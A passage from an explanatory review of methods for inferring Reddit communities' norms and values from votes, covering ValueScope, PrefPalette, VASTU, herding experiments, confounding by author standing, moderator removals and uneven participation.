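| Supportiveness | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Sarcasm | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Humour | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
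| Formality | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 2.57 | none | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The match is close for humour and formality and looser for the next three, but the explanation fails for verbosity because a share can't be greater than 1. Regression to the mean could therefore explain much of the result, though perhaps not all of it. Adding agreement noticeably improves the prediction only for politeness and supportiveness. A better test would predict the size of the change regardless of its direction and measure earlier intensity on a separate sample of comments.

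### Elections, a split and people who move

Park and colleagues also tracked humour and supportiveness at six-month intervals. Both rose steeply in r/democrats and r/republican around the 2020 US presidential election, then declined until 2023. Among finance forums, they studied r/wallstreetbetsnew, which members of r/wallstreetbets founded in 2021 to escape what they saw as a toxic atmosphere. The new forum became more supportive and less humorous, like r/stocks and r/pennystocks, while r/wallstreetbets became less supportive and more humorous.

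It isn't clear what these lines measure. The paper's formula defines intensity as an average of predicted scores. If this average rose before the election, the cause may have been bigger audiences, which would raise the scores of humorous and supportive comments together. But the paper describes the forums as "becoming more supportive", and in another analysis it uses "intensity" to mean how polite or formal people's comments are. If the lines show how people wrote, they measure the descriptive norm and not what members approved of. The divergence after the split makes sense on either reading, since people who leave a forum over its tone will probably write and vote differently from those who stay. But this is a single case, and the split came during a frenzy over GameStop shares that could have changed both forums anyway.

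The analysis of people who comment in more than one forum is more reliable because it compares the same users' real comments in two places, without rewrites or predicted votes. When people went from r/askscience to its parody, their average degree of politeness fell by 0.28 and their humour rose by 0.33. Users of r/wallstreetbets wrote more formally in r/stocks, by 0.13, but hardly changed in r/wallstreetbetsnew. This is good evidence that people adapt to the forum they are in. They could do so because they expect approval, copy what they see around them, or have nothing serious to discuss in a parody.

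### Where votes become values

Park and colleagues link votes to values by definition. Their description of the vote predictor and their glossary both equate "community preference" with the net score, so they treat a prediction of the net score as a prediction of what the community prefers. They don't test whether the voters represent the members, or whether subtracting downvotes from upvotes is a fair way to combine their votes.

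The second step, from norms to values, appears in the caption to the paper's opening diagram, which describes plotting predicted approval against degree as a way "to visualize community values". ValueScope describes values as what a community aspires to, but no part of the method measures that. Yet from a large potential return difference in the gender forums, the paper concludes that these communities strongly prefer norms that "enhance inclusivity and respect". A high total for humour, sarcasm and verbosity does not show that a community holds inclusivity as an ideal. If the predictions are accurate, the curves describe what wins votes. Calling that an injunctive norm also requires the assumptions about voters and totals, and calling it a value requires the further assumption that a community aspires to what it approves of.

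Park and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They note that Jackson's model covers only potential approval, one aspect of a community's norms, and suggest adding measures of what members believe is common. They also mention that they studied only English comments on Reddit and left out moderators, who help shape norms.

The two most important limitations ValueScope acknowledges are that predicting votes on machine-written comments may add noise, and that errors in one model can carry over into the next. It addresses the first with the filters and the expert ratings. For the second, it relies on the comparison between originals and rewrites, and on the agreement between its findings, earlier studies and forum rules. These checks catch random errors better than systematic ones. For example, filters can remove a garbled rewrite, but they won't reveal whether a vote predictor overrates polished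 prose.

### After ValueScope

A current language model would probably write more convincing political comments than the 2024 Llama model ValueScope used, and judge sarcasm more reliably, but it still couldn't supply real votes on comments that nobody posted. Vote predictions also become less accurate on newer comments. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) retrained a version of ValueScope's predictor on 45 subreddits. The retrained predictor picked the higher-scoring comment 83.7% of the time, but only 68.0% of the time on comments from the month after its training data ended.

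PrefPalette, which shares some authors with ValueScope, keeps the rewriting at five degrees but drops Jackson's return potential curve. Instead, a model learns how much weight to give each of 19 qualities when predicting a subreddit's votes. A weight can show that sarcasm matters in a subreddit, but not how much is too much, which Jackson's curve was meant to show.

*Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of norms and AI-generated support in online health communities, measures behaviour more simply. A language model labels whether each response follows a norm, such as citing sources or using coded language. The labels matched human ones fairly well, with F1 scores (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) between 0.70 and 0.95 across 17 norms. Because the labels don't record how closely a response follows a norm, they can't be used to draw a return potential curve.

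## Other ways to learn what a community approves of

ValueScope can only draw curves for behaviour dimensions that researchers chose in advance. If a forum's members care most about accuracy, none of ValueScope's six dimensions will show this. Other researchers have asked a language model to name whatever qualities it finds in popular comments, or trained models to predict votes without naming any qualities. Still others look for values in what members write and use votes only to filter out weak posts.

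### Naming the values in top comments

For *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026) collected 16,000 comments from 80 popular subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022. Each comment had a net score above the 95th percentile for its subreddit. The researchers gave GPT-4o each comment with the one it replied to, and had it list up to three keywords for qualities that might have earned the votes. After merging similar keywords, they had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Humour and "relatable" appeared in almost every subreddit. In 2022, r/legaladvice was the only subreddit where humour wasn't among the values. Other values were less widespread, such as resilience, which appeared in seven subreddits that year.

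Two annotators checked 160 comments and found that 77% of the keywords described something that was really in the comment. But a popular comment can have a quality that did nothing to make it popular. GPT-4o labelled 51% of the 2016 comments as humorous, which sounds like strong evidence that Reddit rewards humour. Whether it is depends on how many ordinary comments are humorous too. This is the base-rate problem, and Bayes's rule makes it precise:

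P(top | joke) / P(top) = P(joke | top) / P(joke)

Suppose that 60% of the comments in a forum's top 5% contain a joke. The table shows what this means for three possible base rates.

| Share of all comments with a joke | Chance that a comment with a joke reaches the top 5% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 10% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 80% | 3.75% |

The top comments look the same in all three forums, even though jokes are twice as likely as other comments to do well in the first, equally likely in the second, and less likely in the third.

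Goyal and colleagues did not extract values from low-scoring comments, so their lists can't distinguish these cases. They told GPT-4o in the prompt that each comment had received many upvotes, which could bias it toward flattering explanations. The model could answer that a comment deserved downvotes instead, but it did so only 135 times in 16,000. A second model, Gemma 3, produced similar lists, but this doesn't show how often the same values would turn up in ordinary comments. The whole GPT-4o extraction cost about $50, so running it on ordinary comments without revealing their scores would be an affordable check.

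A separate test that did include low-scoring comments suggests that the missing comparison matters. The researchers combined older classifiers for supportiveness, agreement and politeness into one measure of prosociality, and tested whether it predicted a high score. More prosocial comments were less likely to score high in 76% of the subreddits with a statistically significant result in 2016, and in 82% in 2022. Yet GPT-4o had named prosociality as a value in 56 of the 80 subreddits in 2016 and 49 in 2022. The classifiers gave a high rating to fewer than half of the comments that GPT-4o called prosocial, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the lists alone are not enough to conclude that those communities reward kindness.

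In an earlier survey, moderators said they wanted to encourage 21 attributes, and the extracted values match 14 of them. This is mildly reassuring, although a list of more than 60 good qualities will overlap with most other such lists. Some of the missing attributes can't be seen in a single comment. For example, a friendly reply doesn't show whether its recipient was a newcomer.

### Predicting which comments score high

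*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares high-scoring comments with low-scoring ones. Its benchmark contains 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. Half are "high", above the 95th percentile of their subreddit's scores, and half are "low", below the 70th. A model has to tell which is which. The benchmark leaves out comments between the two cutoffs, where the differences would be harder to detect.

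The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen high comment above a randomly chosen low one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a model rates two high comments 0.9 and 0.4, and three low ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. It ranks five of the six pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

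| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on one community at a time | 0.74 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 together | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 (small version), trained, also shown the parent comment | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, prompted, also shown the parent comment | 0.62 |
| DialogRPT, trained on Reddit as a whole | 0.59 |
| Non-toxicity | 0.45 |

ModernBERT, a fairly small model that turns text into numbers for a classifier to use, beats the best prompted model by a wide margin. Picking the less toxic comment does slightly worse than guessing, so the high comment in a pair is slightly more likely to be the more toxic one. A filter for toxic language therefore can't replace a measure of approval, though this result is little evidence that members like toxicity.

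With plain prompting, the language models missed over 80% of the high comments. The VASTU researchers examined 150 errors GPT-4o made when reasoning step by step, and found that it often dismissed short remarks as low effort, marked comments down for casual swearing and failed to recognise in-jokes on gaming forums. It also overrated confident but wrong answers in places like r/AskHistorians. The researchers conclude that the models apply a generic idea of quality where they need local knowledge.

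That is plausible, but the wording of the prompt probably made the models look worse than they are. They had to predict whether a comment would land in the top 5% of upvotes, whereas half of the comments in the test were high. A model that applied the 5% figure literally would answer "low" for nearly every comment it was unsure about. The prompted models also gave only one-word verdicts, so their AUROC is the average of the share of high comments labeled high and the share of low comments labeled low. A model that misses 80% of the high comments can therefore reach at most (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6, even if it labels every low comment correctly. Asking which of two comments scored higher avoids the problem. Li and colleagues' study tested models on such pairs, and GPT-4o was right 57.9% of the time, so it does seem to have little ability to predict local approval.

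Training ModernBERT on each community separately, rather than on pooled data, improved its AUROC by only 0.01. The VASTU researchers take this improvement as evidence that value depends on context. A gap this small could equally mean that the 15 communities mostly reward the same things, or that the pooled model may infer the forum from the topic of its comments and adjust its predictions. The local models also had far fewer training examples, which would hide some of their advantage.

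These figures are also dated. The comments are from 2016 and 2017, and the prompted models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. *CommunityBench* (2026) uses material up to September 2025 from 6,919 communities and tests open-weight models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. According to the VASTU paper, models also struggled with community-specific preferences on that benchmark. But neither benchmark includes the strongest models of late 2026, so 0.62 may not be the limit of what prompting can do.

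### Splitting approval into attributes

A predictor like ModernBERT gives a rating without a reason. The attribute weights in PrefPalette are meant to supply that reason. Nine of its 19 attributes concern style and manner, such as verbosity and empathy. The other ten are basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition and security.

The attributes add little to the predictions. PrefPalette was right 84.9% of the time, only 1.2 percentage points more than the retrained ValueScope predictor, which uses no attributes. PrefPalette is therefore interesting mainly for its weights, some of which look sensible. Verbosity ranks first in r/AskHistorians, and sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance. Others are puzzling, such as tradition ranking first in r/2meirl4meirl, a forum for bleak memes.

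Weights of this kind are always positive, so they show that an attribute helps the prediction but not whether the community likes or dislikes it. Sarcasm could get the same weight in a forum that hates it as in one that loves it. Li and colleagues checked direction in r/AskHistorians by comparing attributes with votes. Longer comments tended to do better, but the correlation was 0.12, so length accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in votes. For "stimulation", the other attribute with a high weight, annotators compared 100 pairs of comments and the correlation was 0.10. Power, which had a low weight, had a correlation of -0.06. With 100 pairs, differences of this size can easily arise by chance, so the check offers little support for the weights.

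### Looking for values in the writing itself

*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measures Schwartz's values directly. One classifier estimates whether a text concerns a value, and another estimates whether the text supports or opposes it. "I never went to church", for example, concerns tradition but opposes it. The researchers applied both classifiers to about nine million posts and comments in 11,616 subreddits and averaged the results for each subreddit. They kept only texts with at least ten upvotes but otherwise ignored the votes, so the method measures which values members write about and whether they support or oppose them, not what other members approve of.

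The classifiers are moderately accurate. The first classifier's ranking of texts had a correlation of 0.51 with human annotators' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between annotators was 0.63.

Borenstein and colleagues also compared their results with surveys, which hardly anyone else in this field has done. Subreddits for more religious US states had more writing about tradition, with a correlation of 0.63. But this figure uses only the first classifier, so it shows that people there discuss tradition more, not that they support it. For example, r/atheism and r/religion both scored high on tradition but opposed it. Across 32 countries, the average correlation between values on Reddit and values in questionnaires was -0.03, which is close to zero. The researchers suggest that Reddit's users differ from the survey respondents, or that people behave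 differently online, and they advise against using such results as a direct proxy for the values of the wider population.

### What good and bad predictions mean

Predicting votes is the easiest of these methods to test, because anyone can count the correct predictions. But accurate predictions only show that votes follow a pattern. Suppose regulars on a photography forum upvote every comment that mentions a certain moderator's cat. A model would soon learn to predict these votes very well, yet no member would call mentioning the cat a standard for judging comments. PrefPalette reached 90.6% accuracy in r/AskOuija, where people spell out joke answers one letter per comment, but that is little reason to think the community has unusually clear values.

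Like the retrained ValueScope predictor, PrefPalette lost nearly 16 percentage points of accuracy on the next month's comments. Communities seldom change their values that fast, so much of what the model had learned was probably short-lived, such as that year's topics and running jokes.

Knowing which features a model relies on isn't enough to establish what a community values. In VASTU, supportive and polite language counted in a comment's favour in advice forums and against it in gaming forums. VASTU found that such patterns were stable and suggests that its models learned genuine norms, but its limitations section concedes that the features may be "surface regularities". The second interpretation is safer, because a feature can be stable without reflecting a norm. Researchers would need an experiment or a careful causal comparison to show that a quality earns votes, and evidence about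 what members endorse to show that they value it.

Poor predictions may also mean either that the votes are close to random or that the model is too weak to find the pattern. The simplest way to tell is to try a better model on the same comments. GPT-4o's 0.62 can't be entirely due to noisy votes, because ModernBERT got 0.74. Adding the parent comment to the trained Gemma model's input raised its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.71, so missing information caused part of its earlier shortfall.

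This doesn't reveal how much better than 0.74 a model could do. For that, one needs to know how consistent the voters are. Since individual votes on Reddit are secret, a researcher could recruit two random panels of members and have both vote on the same pairs of comments. If each panel picks the comment that the whole membership would prefer with probability q, and all pairs are equally hard, the panels will agree with probability

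q² + (1 − q)²

If they agree on 68% of pairs, q is 0.8, and even a perfect model would match a panel's choice only 80% of the time. A model at 62% could then improve by up to 18 percentage points. If they agree on just 52%, q is 0.6, and a model at 60% is already as accurate as it can be.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested for weak models in another way. They had language models rate stories from r/WritingPrompts on criteria that can be put into words, such as whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the story aloud. The ratings predicted upvotes with an AUROC of 0.61 using eight criteria and 0.67 using 144. The researchers estimated that more criteria would add almost nothing, and that better prompts and judges would not close the gap to a model trained on the full text, which reached 0.79.

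Some of that model's lead was spurious. Its AUROC fell towards 0.73 as Spangher and colleagues removed the influence of features unrelated to quality, such as clues to the time of posting, so about a fifth of its apparent improvement over guessing came from those features. The rest of the lead, from 0.67 to 0.73, seems to reflect a real pattern in readers' votes that none of the named criteria captures. On r/Jokes, by contrast, named criteria accounted for about 85% of what the full model could predict. Researchers can't ask members whether they endorse a pattern that nobody can yet describe.

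## What moves a score besides the behaviour

The first of the five assumptions is that a score reflects the behaviour and not its circumstances. If the blunt reply about the bicycle lock scored 8, its bluntness may not be the reason. The author may be a popular regular, the thread may have had an unusual number of readers, or the first reader may have upvoted by accident and influenced the rest.

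### Which causes mislead

In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to their effects. Researchers want to measure the effect of behaviour on score, but arrows also run to the score from the topic, the time of posting, the author's standing in the community, the comment's position on the page and the votes it already has. A popular topic or a busy hour brings more readers, and members may upvote an author they know. People read the top of the page more than the bottom. Earlier votes can move a comment up or down the page and can also sway the people who read it.

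Another factor that affects the score does little harm unless it is also associated with the behaviour. Suppose regulars get more votes than newcomers but are just as blunt. Their popularity would make scores noisier, but over thousands of comments it wouldn't favour blunt comments or gentle ones. In practice, regulars have had time to learn what their forum likes, and many people who disliked its manners have left. So standing is probably a confound, meaning that it is associated with the behaviour and also affects the score. Topic is another, since people write differently about tax law and about a death in the family. Time of posting is also one if the first replies in a thread tend to be blunt because the people posting them were in a hurry.

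A comment's position and earlier votes partly result from the behaviour. If a gentle comment pleases its first few readers, it rises, more people see it, and it collects more votes. Those extra votes are a consequence of its gentleness, but they exaggerate how much readers prefer it. Moderator removal also depends on the behaviour, and it determines which comments keep collecting votes and which scores a researcher sees.

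### How one point becomes seven

An invented forum has equal numbers of gentle and harsh comments. Established members write 80% of the gentle comments and 20% of the harsh ones, and newcomers write the rest. A harsh comment from a newcomer scores 2 points. A comment scores 10 points more if an established member wrote it, but only 1 point more if it is gentle.

| | Score if the author is established | Score if the author is a newcomer | Average |
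|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle comments | 13 (80% of them) | 3 (20%) | 11 |
| Harsh comments | 12 (20% of them) | 2 (80%) | 4 |

A researcher who compares the averages will find that gentle comments score 7 points higher. Yet in either column, gentleness is worth 1 point. The other 6 come from standing:

raw gap = effect of gentleness + effect of standing × difference in established members' share
= 1 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 7

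Collecting more comments wouldn't help, because the gap would still be 7 with a million comments. The confound can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. If members disliked gentleness enough to take off 3 points for it, gentle comments would still score 3 points higher on average, and the researcher would report that the forum prefers them.

### Votes that breed votes

Herding, the tendency to follow earlier votes, is hard to detect by watching a forum. As Sinan Aral of MIT told MIT News, a few early votes may have attracted more and produced a high score, or the comment may simply be good. To separate the two, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on a social news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave new comments a fake upvote, a fake downvote or no vote. Of the 101,281 comments in the experiment, 4,049 got the upvote, 1,942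 got the downvote and 95,290 were left alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. Users then cast 308,515 votes of their own, about three per comment.

The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely than usual to upvote it too. This increase is relative, so if 50 in every 1,000 first viewers would normally have upvoted, about 66 would have done so after a fake upvote. Comments given a fake upvote ended with ratings 25% higher on average than untouched ones. Fake downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but also extra upvotes from users who seem to have wanted to correct them. The two reactions cancelled out, so the final ratings were about the same as those of untouched comments.

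A fake vote could change who votes or how they vote. Taylor's summary of the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could follow the same users over time and see whether they upvoted, downvoted or abstained. The fake votes brought in more voters, but there was little sign that these were a different kind of voter. The fake votes did change the proportion of upvotes within groups of users, so at least some people's opinions must have changed. A score therefore partly reflects voters' reactions to the score itself.

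*Meta*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the forum's voting system, points out that the site with the fake upvotes didn't sort comments by popularity. The upvotes therefore had their effect without moving a comment up the page. The effect might be larger on Reddit, where votes also determine position.

For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger cast random votes on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 Reddit comments between September 2013 and January 2014, then checked the scores four days later. They subtracted their own votes before comparing the groups' scores.

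| | After a random upvote | After a random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the 2013 site | 25% higher | No lasting difference |
| Reddit posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit comments | No significant change in the average | 37% lower |

Reddit users did not offset arbitrary downvotes on comments. Glenski and Weninger suggest that visibility explains this. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so in a large thread a single early downvote could push a comment out of sight, where nobody would offset the downvote. They also attribute most of the gain for upvoted posts to visibility. The direction of these effects is more certain than the exact percentages, because a few enormous scores dominate the averages and most comments never receive any votes.

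Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, asked in MIT News whether the bias towards positive herding was peculiar to the first site, and the Reddit comments suggest that it may have been. Both experiments nevertheless found that an arbitrary early vote can change the final score. Voters may not notice this influence. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on how they voted, so asking members why they upvoted something won't reveal how much they followed others.

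The effect of herding on an estimate of a norm depends on why people cast the early votes. The effects of chance early votes mostly cancel out over thousands of comments. But if members slightly prefer gentle comments, those comments will get slightly more early upvotes, and herding will enlarge the difference. If early voters are instead rewarding established authors, herding will enlarge the advantage those authors have.

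Herding also makes it harder to compare communities. Muchnik and colleagues found herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. A politics forum could therefore show a larger gap than an IT forum even if their members like gentleness equally. ValueScope's curves for different topics may differ partly for this reason.

### What a high score says about quality

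An earlier experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Watts suggests that scores have some meaning even when early luck matters this much. The researchers set up an online music market and divided its visitors into separate "worlds". In some worlds, people could see how often others in the same world had downloaded each song. In the independent condition they couldn't, so the researchers used a song's success there to measure its quality.

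The same songs did not become equally popular everywhere. In *The difference between a herd and a crowd*, Haldar quotes the researchers' conclusion that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but "almost any other result is possible". Salganik and Watts later showed visitors a reversed popularity ranking, and some of the false popularity became real over time.

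If comments behave like songs, a very high score is decent evidence that a comment was not terrible, but a difference between two middling scores may be luck. Studying thousands of comments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a subreddit has only one history, like a single world in the music market. If a few witty comments happened to do well in its first months, later members may have copied them, and wit may now earn votes partly because of that accident. The norm would still be real, but it would be a poor guide to what the members would have preferred if they had started again.

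### Position and timing

A post's position can change its score even if voters don't influence each other's opinions, because people can't vote on what they don't see. In an experiment that Glenski and Weninger describe, Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg asked people to rate the same posts in different orders. Random order gave the least biased ratings, but it also showed people a lot of dull material. Ranking posts by their existing votes gave inconsistent results, because small early differences led to very different final ratings.

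A reply's position also depends on what it replies to. A mediocre reply directly below a popular comment may have thousands of readers, while a better one deep in an obscure branch has only a few. Glenski and Weninger did not record where in a thread their comments appeared, so they couldn't measure how much this mattered. If people match their tone to the comment above, so that harsh comments attract harsh replies, position confounds the relationship between tone and score as well as being a result of votes.

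Early comments have longer to collect votes and usually appear when a thread is busiest. If a put-down takes ten seconds to write and a patient explanation takes twenty minutes, this head start can make a community seem to value harshness more than it does. Much of the accuracy of ValueScope's vote predictor came from posting times, though that doesn't show which behaviours benefit from timing.

Some users downvote posts ranked just above their own, or rival posts about the same news, to improve their own ranking rather than to express disapproval. Reddit also blurred its published vote counts to hinder spammers, and since 2014 the scores it displays have been only approximately accurate. The blurring probably has little effect on averages over many posts, but it matters when a score is 2 or 3.

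### Comments that disappear

Moderators tend to remove the behaviour that a community disapproves of most. Imagine ten harsh comments on a forum. Six are merely brusque and score +1 each. The other four are vicious insults that would each have ended at -20. Harsh comments would then average

(6 × 1 − 4 × 20) / 10 = −7.4

If moderators delete the insults within minutes and the researcher leaves deleted comments out, the average becomes +1, and the forum appears to approve mildly of harshness. A forum with less active moderators would still show the −7.4 average, so the researcher could conclude that the stricter forum is more tolerant.

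Keeping removed comments in the data causes a different error. A comment that a moderator deleted after one minute will have a score near zero, as it would if hundreds of readers had seen it and been indifferent. If comments of that kind usually score well, the researcher may attribute the low score to voters instead of the moderator.

Removal also changes which harsh or funny comments remain. If moderators delete most jokes but spare those that also answer the question well, the surviving jokes will have high scores, partly because they contain good answers. Park and colleagues offer roughly this explanation for r/askscience, which bans jokes yet appeared to like humour. If they are right, a member who adds a joke to an ordinary answer should not expect more votes, and moderators may delete her comment.

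If moderators agreed to share their removal logs, a researcher could report separately how often they remove posts at each level of harshness and how voters rate the posts that remain. The removal rates would reflect the moderators' standards, which may differ from the members'.

### Random votes and closer comparisons

The two experiments assigned comments' first votes at random, so neither good writing nor a famous author could explain the difference in later votes. But the experiments only measure how a vote affects later votes. In the invented forum, established members would still write most of the gentle comments, and the gap in scores between gentle and harsh comments would remain.

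Removing every confound would require randomising the behaviour. For example, a researcher could write a gentle and a harsh version of the same advice, post one at random, and repeat this hundreds of times from comparable accounts. *The Language of Approval* rules out experiments that manipulate users' content as unethical or unrealistic. Having a panel of consenting members vote on both versions in a copy of the forum would avoid the ethical problem but lose some realism. Hiding the scores and shuffling the comments there would also remove herding and position effects.

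It takes less work to compare comments only with others posted in the same thread at about the same time, and this removes most of the influence of topic and timing. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, made for training language models, uses a related rule and keeps only pairs in which the later comment has the higher score. But neither method removes the influence of the author's standing. If every thread in the invented forum has the same mix of authors, the gap within each thread is still 7 points.

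### Statistical control

A researcher can control for standing by comparing authors with equal standing. In the invented forum, this comparison gives the correct answer of 1 point.

*The Language of Approval* applied this idea to 11 million posts made in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. It used the first two weeks to measure each author's record, including how often they posted, how often moderators removed their posts and how well their posts usually scored. For the rest of the period, it compared posts in the top quarter of scores for their subreddit and month with posts in the bottom half. The researchers grouped posts within each subreddit by how likely they were to do well given the author's record. They then estimated how a post's language changed its odds of a high score, also adjusting for account age, day and hour.

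Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 43% higher odds do not mean a 43% higher chance. The last column below shows what each result would mean for a post that otherwise had a 25% chance of a high score.

| Difference between posts | Change in odds | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| More of a broad discussion prompt, less of a narrow request for help | +43% | 32% |
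| Easier to read | +40% | 32% |
| More of its sentences are questions | −29% | 19% |
| More toxic | −5% | 24% |
| Account less than 90 days old | −6% | 24% |

Except for account age, each row compares posts one standard deviation apart on the quality in question.

These estimates are much better than raw averages because they account for at least part of the influence of standing, subreddit and time. They are causal only if no unmeasured factor affects both a post's language and its chance of a high score. The researchers say this assumption cannot be tested.

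The full size of the apparent penalty for questions is also hard to believe. The study didn't control for whether a post included a picture, for example. A striking photograph can collect thousands of upvotes under a plain title, while a post that asks a question is more often just text. Some of the penalty for questions could therefore be a reward for pictures. The study lists attached media among the influences its language measures may miss. Its results were similar in the two halves of the study period, with a correlation of 0.76, but pictures were presumably as popular in August as in June, so this consistency can't rule them out as a confound.

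Another problem with the result for discussion prompts is that the posts differ in purpose as well as style. A program arranged the posts by similarity of meaning, and the researchers read those at each end of the main direction of difference and named it with help from GPT-5. One person might ask how to fix a printer, while another asks what everyone thinks of printers. The first person couldn't raise her chances by 7 percentage points by rewording her post as a discussion prompt, because she would no longer be asking for what she needs.

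The study did not control for early votes or page position. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the total effect of a writing style, including any lucky rise up the page, because controlling for position would remove part of that effect. But it means the estimates include herding, so they don't measure how strongly individual readers feel.

A factor that is measured poorly can also distort the comparison. In the invented forum, the researcher might have to guess from account records which authors are established. If she is right about 80% of them, regardless of whether their comments are gentle or harsh, the gap between gentle and harsh comments within each of her groups will still be 5.4 points. At 95% accuracy it will still be 2.6 points, more than twice the true effect. Two weeks of activity and the age of an account are useful clues to standing, but they hardly capture whether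 members know and like someone.

The 6% figure for newcomers doesn't settle how much standing matters either. It compares new accounts with older ones after adjusting for past scores, activity and other parts of an author's record, which removes most of the measurable advantages of being established. The study also included only authors who had posted during the first two weeks, so it left out people who first posted later in the summer.

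### What rewriting can remove

Park and colleagues write that comparing comments with their rewrites "ensures that any confounding factors are controlled". The original and the rewrite have the same imagined author, post and time, but the predicted scores come from a model that learned from real comments, which differed in those factors.

Suppose we train the model on the invented forum, giving it the text of each comment but not its author. Gentle comments there average 11 points and harsh ones 4, so the model learns to predict those scores. If we then rewrite a newcomer's harsh comment to be gentle, the model predicts 4 for the original and 11 for the rewrite, and the method attributes the 7-point difference to gentleness. But the original actually scored 2, and the gentle version would have scored 3 if she had posted it, a gain of only 1 point.

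Rewriting therefore shows which wording the model associates with votes, but not why the two go together. It separates wording from other influences better when those influences are part of the model's input. If gentle comments do well only because they tend to appear under popular posts, a model that is given the post's title can learn to predict the extra votes from the title instead of the tone. The rewrite keeps the same title, so that advantage cancels out when the two versions are compared. This requires enough harsh comments under popular posts and enough gentle ones under unpopular posts for the model to separate the two influences.

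Park and colleagues tried giving their predictor information about authors, and on average it didn't help. Accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points in r/libertarian and by 0.4 in r/stocks, but in none of the other 11 subreddits. If standing mattered as much as it does in the invented forum, author data should have made a large difference. In that forum, a model given only the text would pick the higher-scoring of two comments about 85% of the time, leaving out ties, while one also given the author's standing would always be right. Real votes are much noisier, but the lack of improvement is still some evidence that no confound of that size affects ValueScope's curves.

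The strength of this evidence depends on whether the predictor could use the data it was given. In r/democrats, its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 70.4% when it received author data. A model that used the extra information well, or ignored it, should not have become so much worse. The predictor could learn little from a username, for instance, if the author appeared only a few times in the training data.

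Accuracy is also the wrong measure for this purpose. Suppose established members wrote all the gentle comments and newcomers all the harsh ones. The text alone would then show an author's standing, so adding author data would not improve accuracy. Yet the model's estimate of the effect of gentleness would be 11 points instead of 1. An accuracy test becomes less able to detect this error as the link between standing and style gets stronger.

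A more informative test would be to add each author's past scores and length of membership to the predictor's inputs, redraw the approval curves, and check whether they change. If the curve for supportiveness in r/askscience became much flatter, the author's standing would probably explain part of the original result. If the curve stayed the same, standing would be a less likely explanation, but other factors missing from the inputs could still affect the result.

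## Whose votes are counted and what a total leaves out

Sixteen people voted on the reply about the bicycle lock, twelve for it and four against. Suppose the forum has 1,200 members, of whom 400 like blunt replies and 800 dislike them. If 3% of those who like bluntness vote, but only 0.5% of those who dislike it, the reply gets twelve upvotes and four downvotes, even though two thirds of the members dislike its tone. The error comes from the difference in turnout between the two groups, not from low turnout alone. If 1% of each group had voted, the reply would have received four upvotes and eight downvotes, matching the majority's view.

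### The active few

Most contributions attract very few votes, as the experiments with fake votes showed. Reddit doesn't reveal who votes, but X (formerly Twitter) publishes the ratings from Community Notes, in which users write notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found a Gini coefficient of 0.718 for the number of ratings each rater cast. The coefficient is 0 if all raters cast the same number and approaches 1 if one person casts them all. A value of about 0.72 could result, for example, if a tenth of the raters cast 82% of the ratings.

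Posting is also uneven. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans through Reddit advertisements and had them discuss 20 political issues in six private subreddits for four weeks. Only 331 commented. They wrote an average of about 17 comments, but one wrote 114. All 520 had agreed to take part, and some could earn $2 for each day they commented, so the silent share of an ordinary forum is probably larger.

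People who stayed silent were more likely to find the discussions toxic and disrespectful. Among those who commented, however, the people who found the discussions toxic wrote more. Men and people with a strong interest in politics also wrote more. A forum's comments may therefore overrepresent people who tolerate or enjoy hostility. Oswald and colleagues did not study who votes, but they found that participants commented more after their earlier comments had scored well. If that link is causal, voters also influence who keeps commenting, and a style that early voters dislike may become rare before a researcher collects any data.

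### Silence

According to spiral of silence theory, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes their view look even rarer. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, tested this with members of twelve political subreddits. A language model proposed controversial topics, and members of two large subreddits helped remove unsuitable ones. Participants then said which side they took on a topic and whether they thought most of the subreddit agreed with them. They also imagined a thread where nobody had yet expressed their view, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to express that view there.

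When people believed they were in the minority, 72.1% of their answers about how likely they were to post were 4 or lower, which Zhao and colleagues count as silence. Silence was also common when people believed they were in the majority, where they would probably have posted only about half of their views (the paper gives 47.2% in one place and 52.8% in another). The final analysis covers 439 answers from only 58 people, and it measures what they expected to do rather than what they did.

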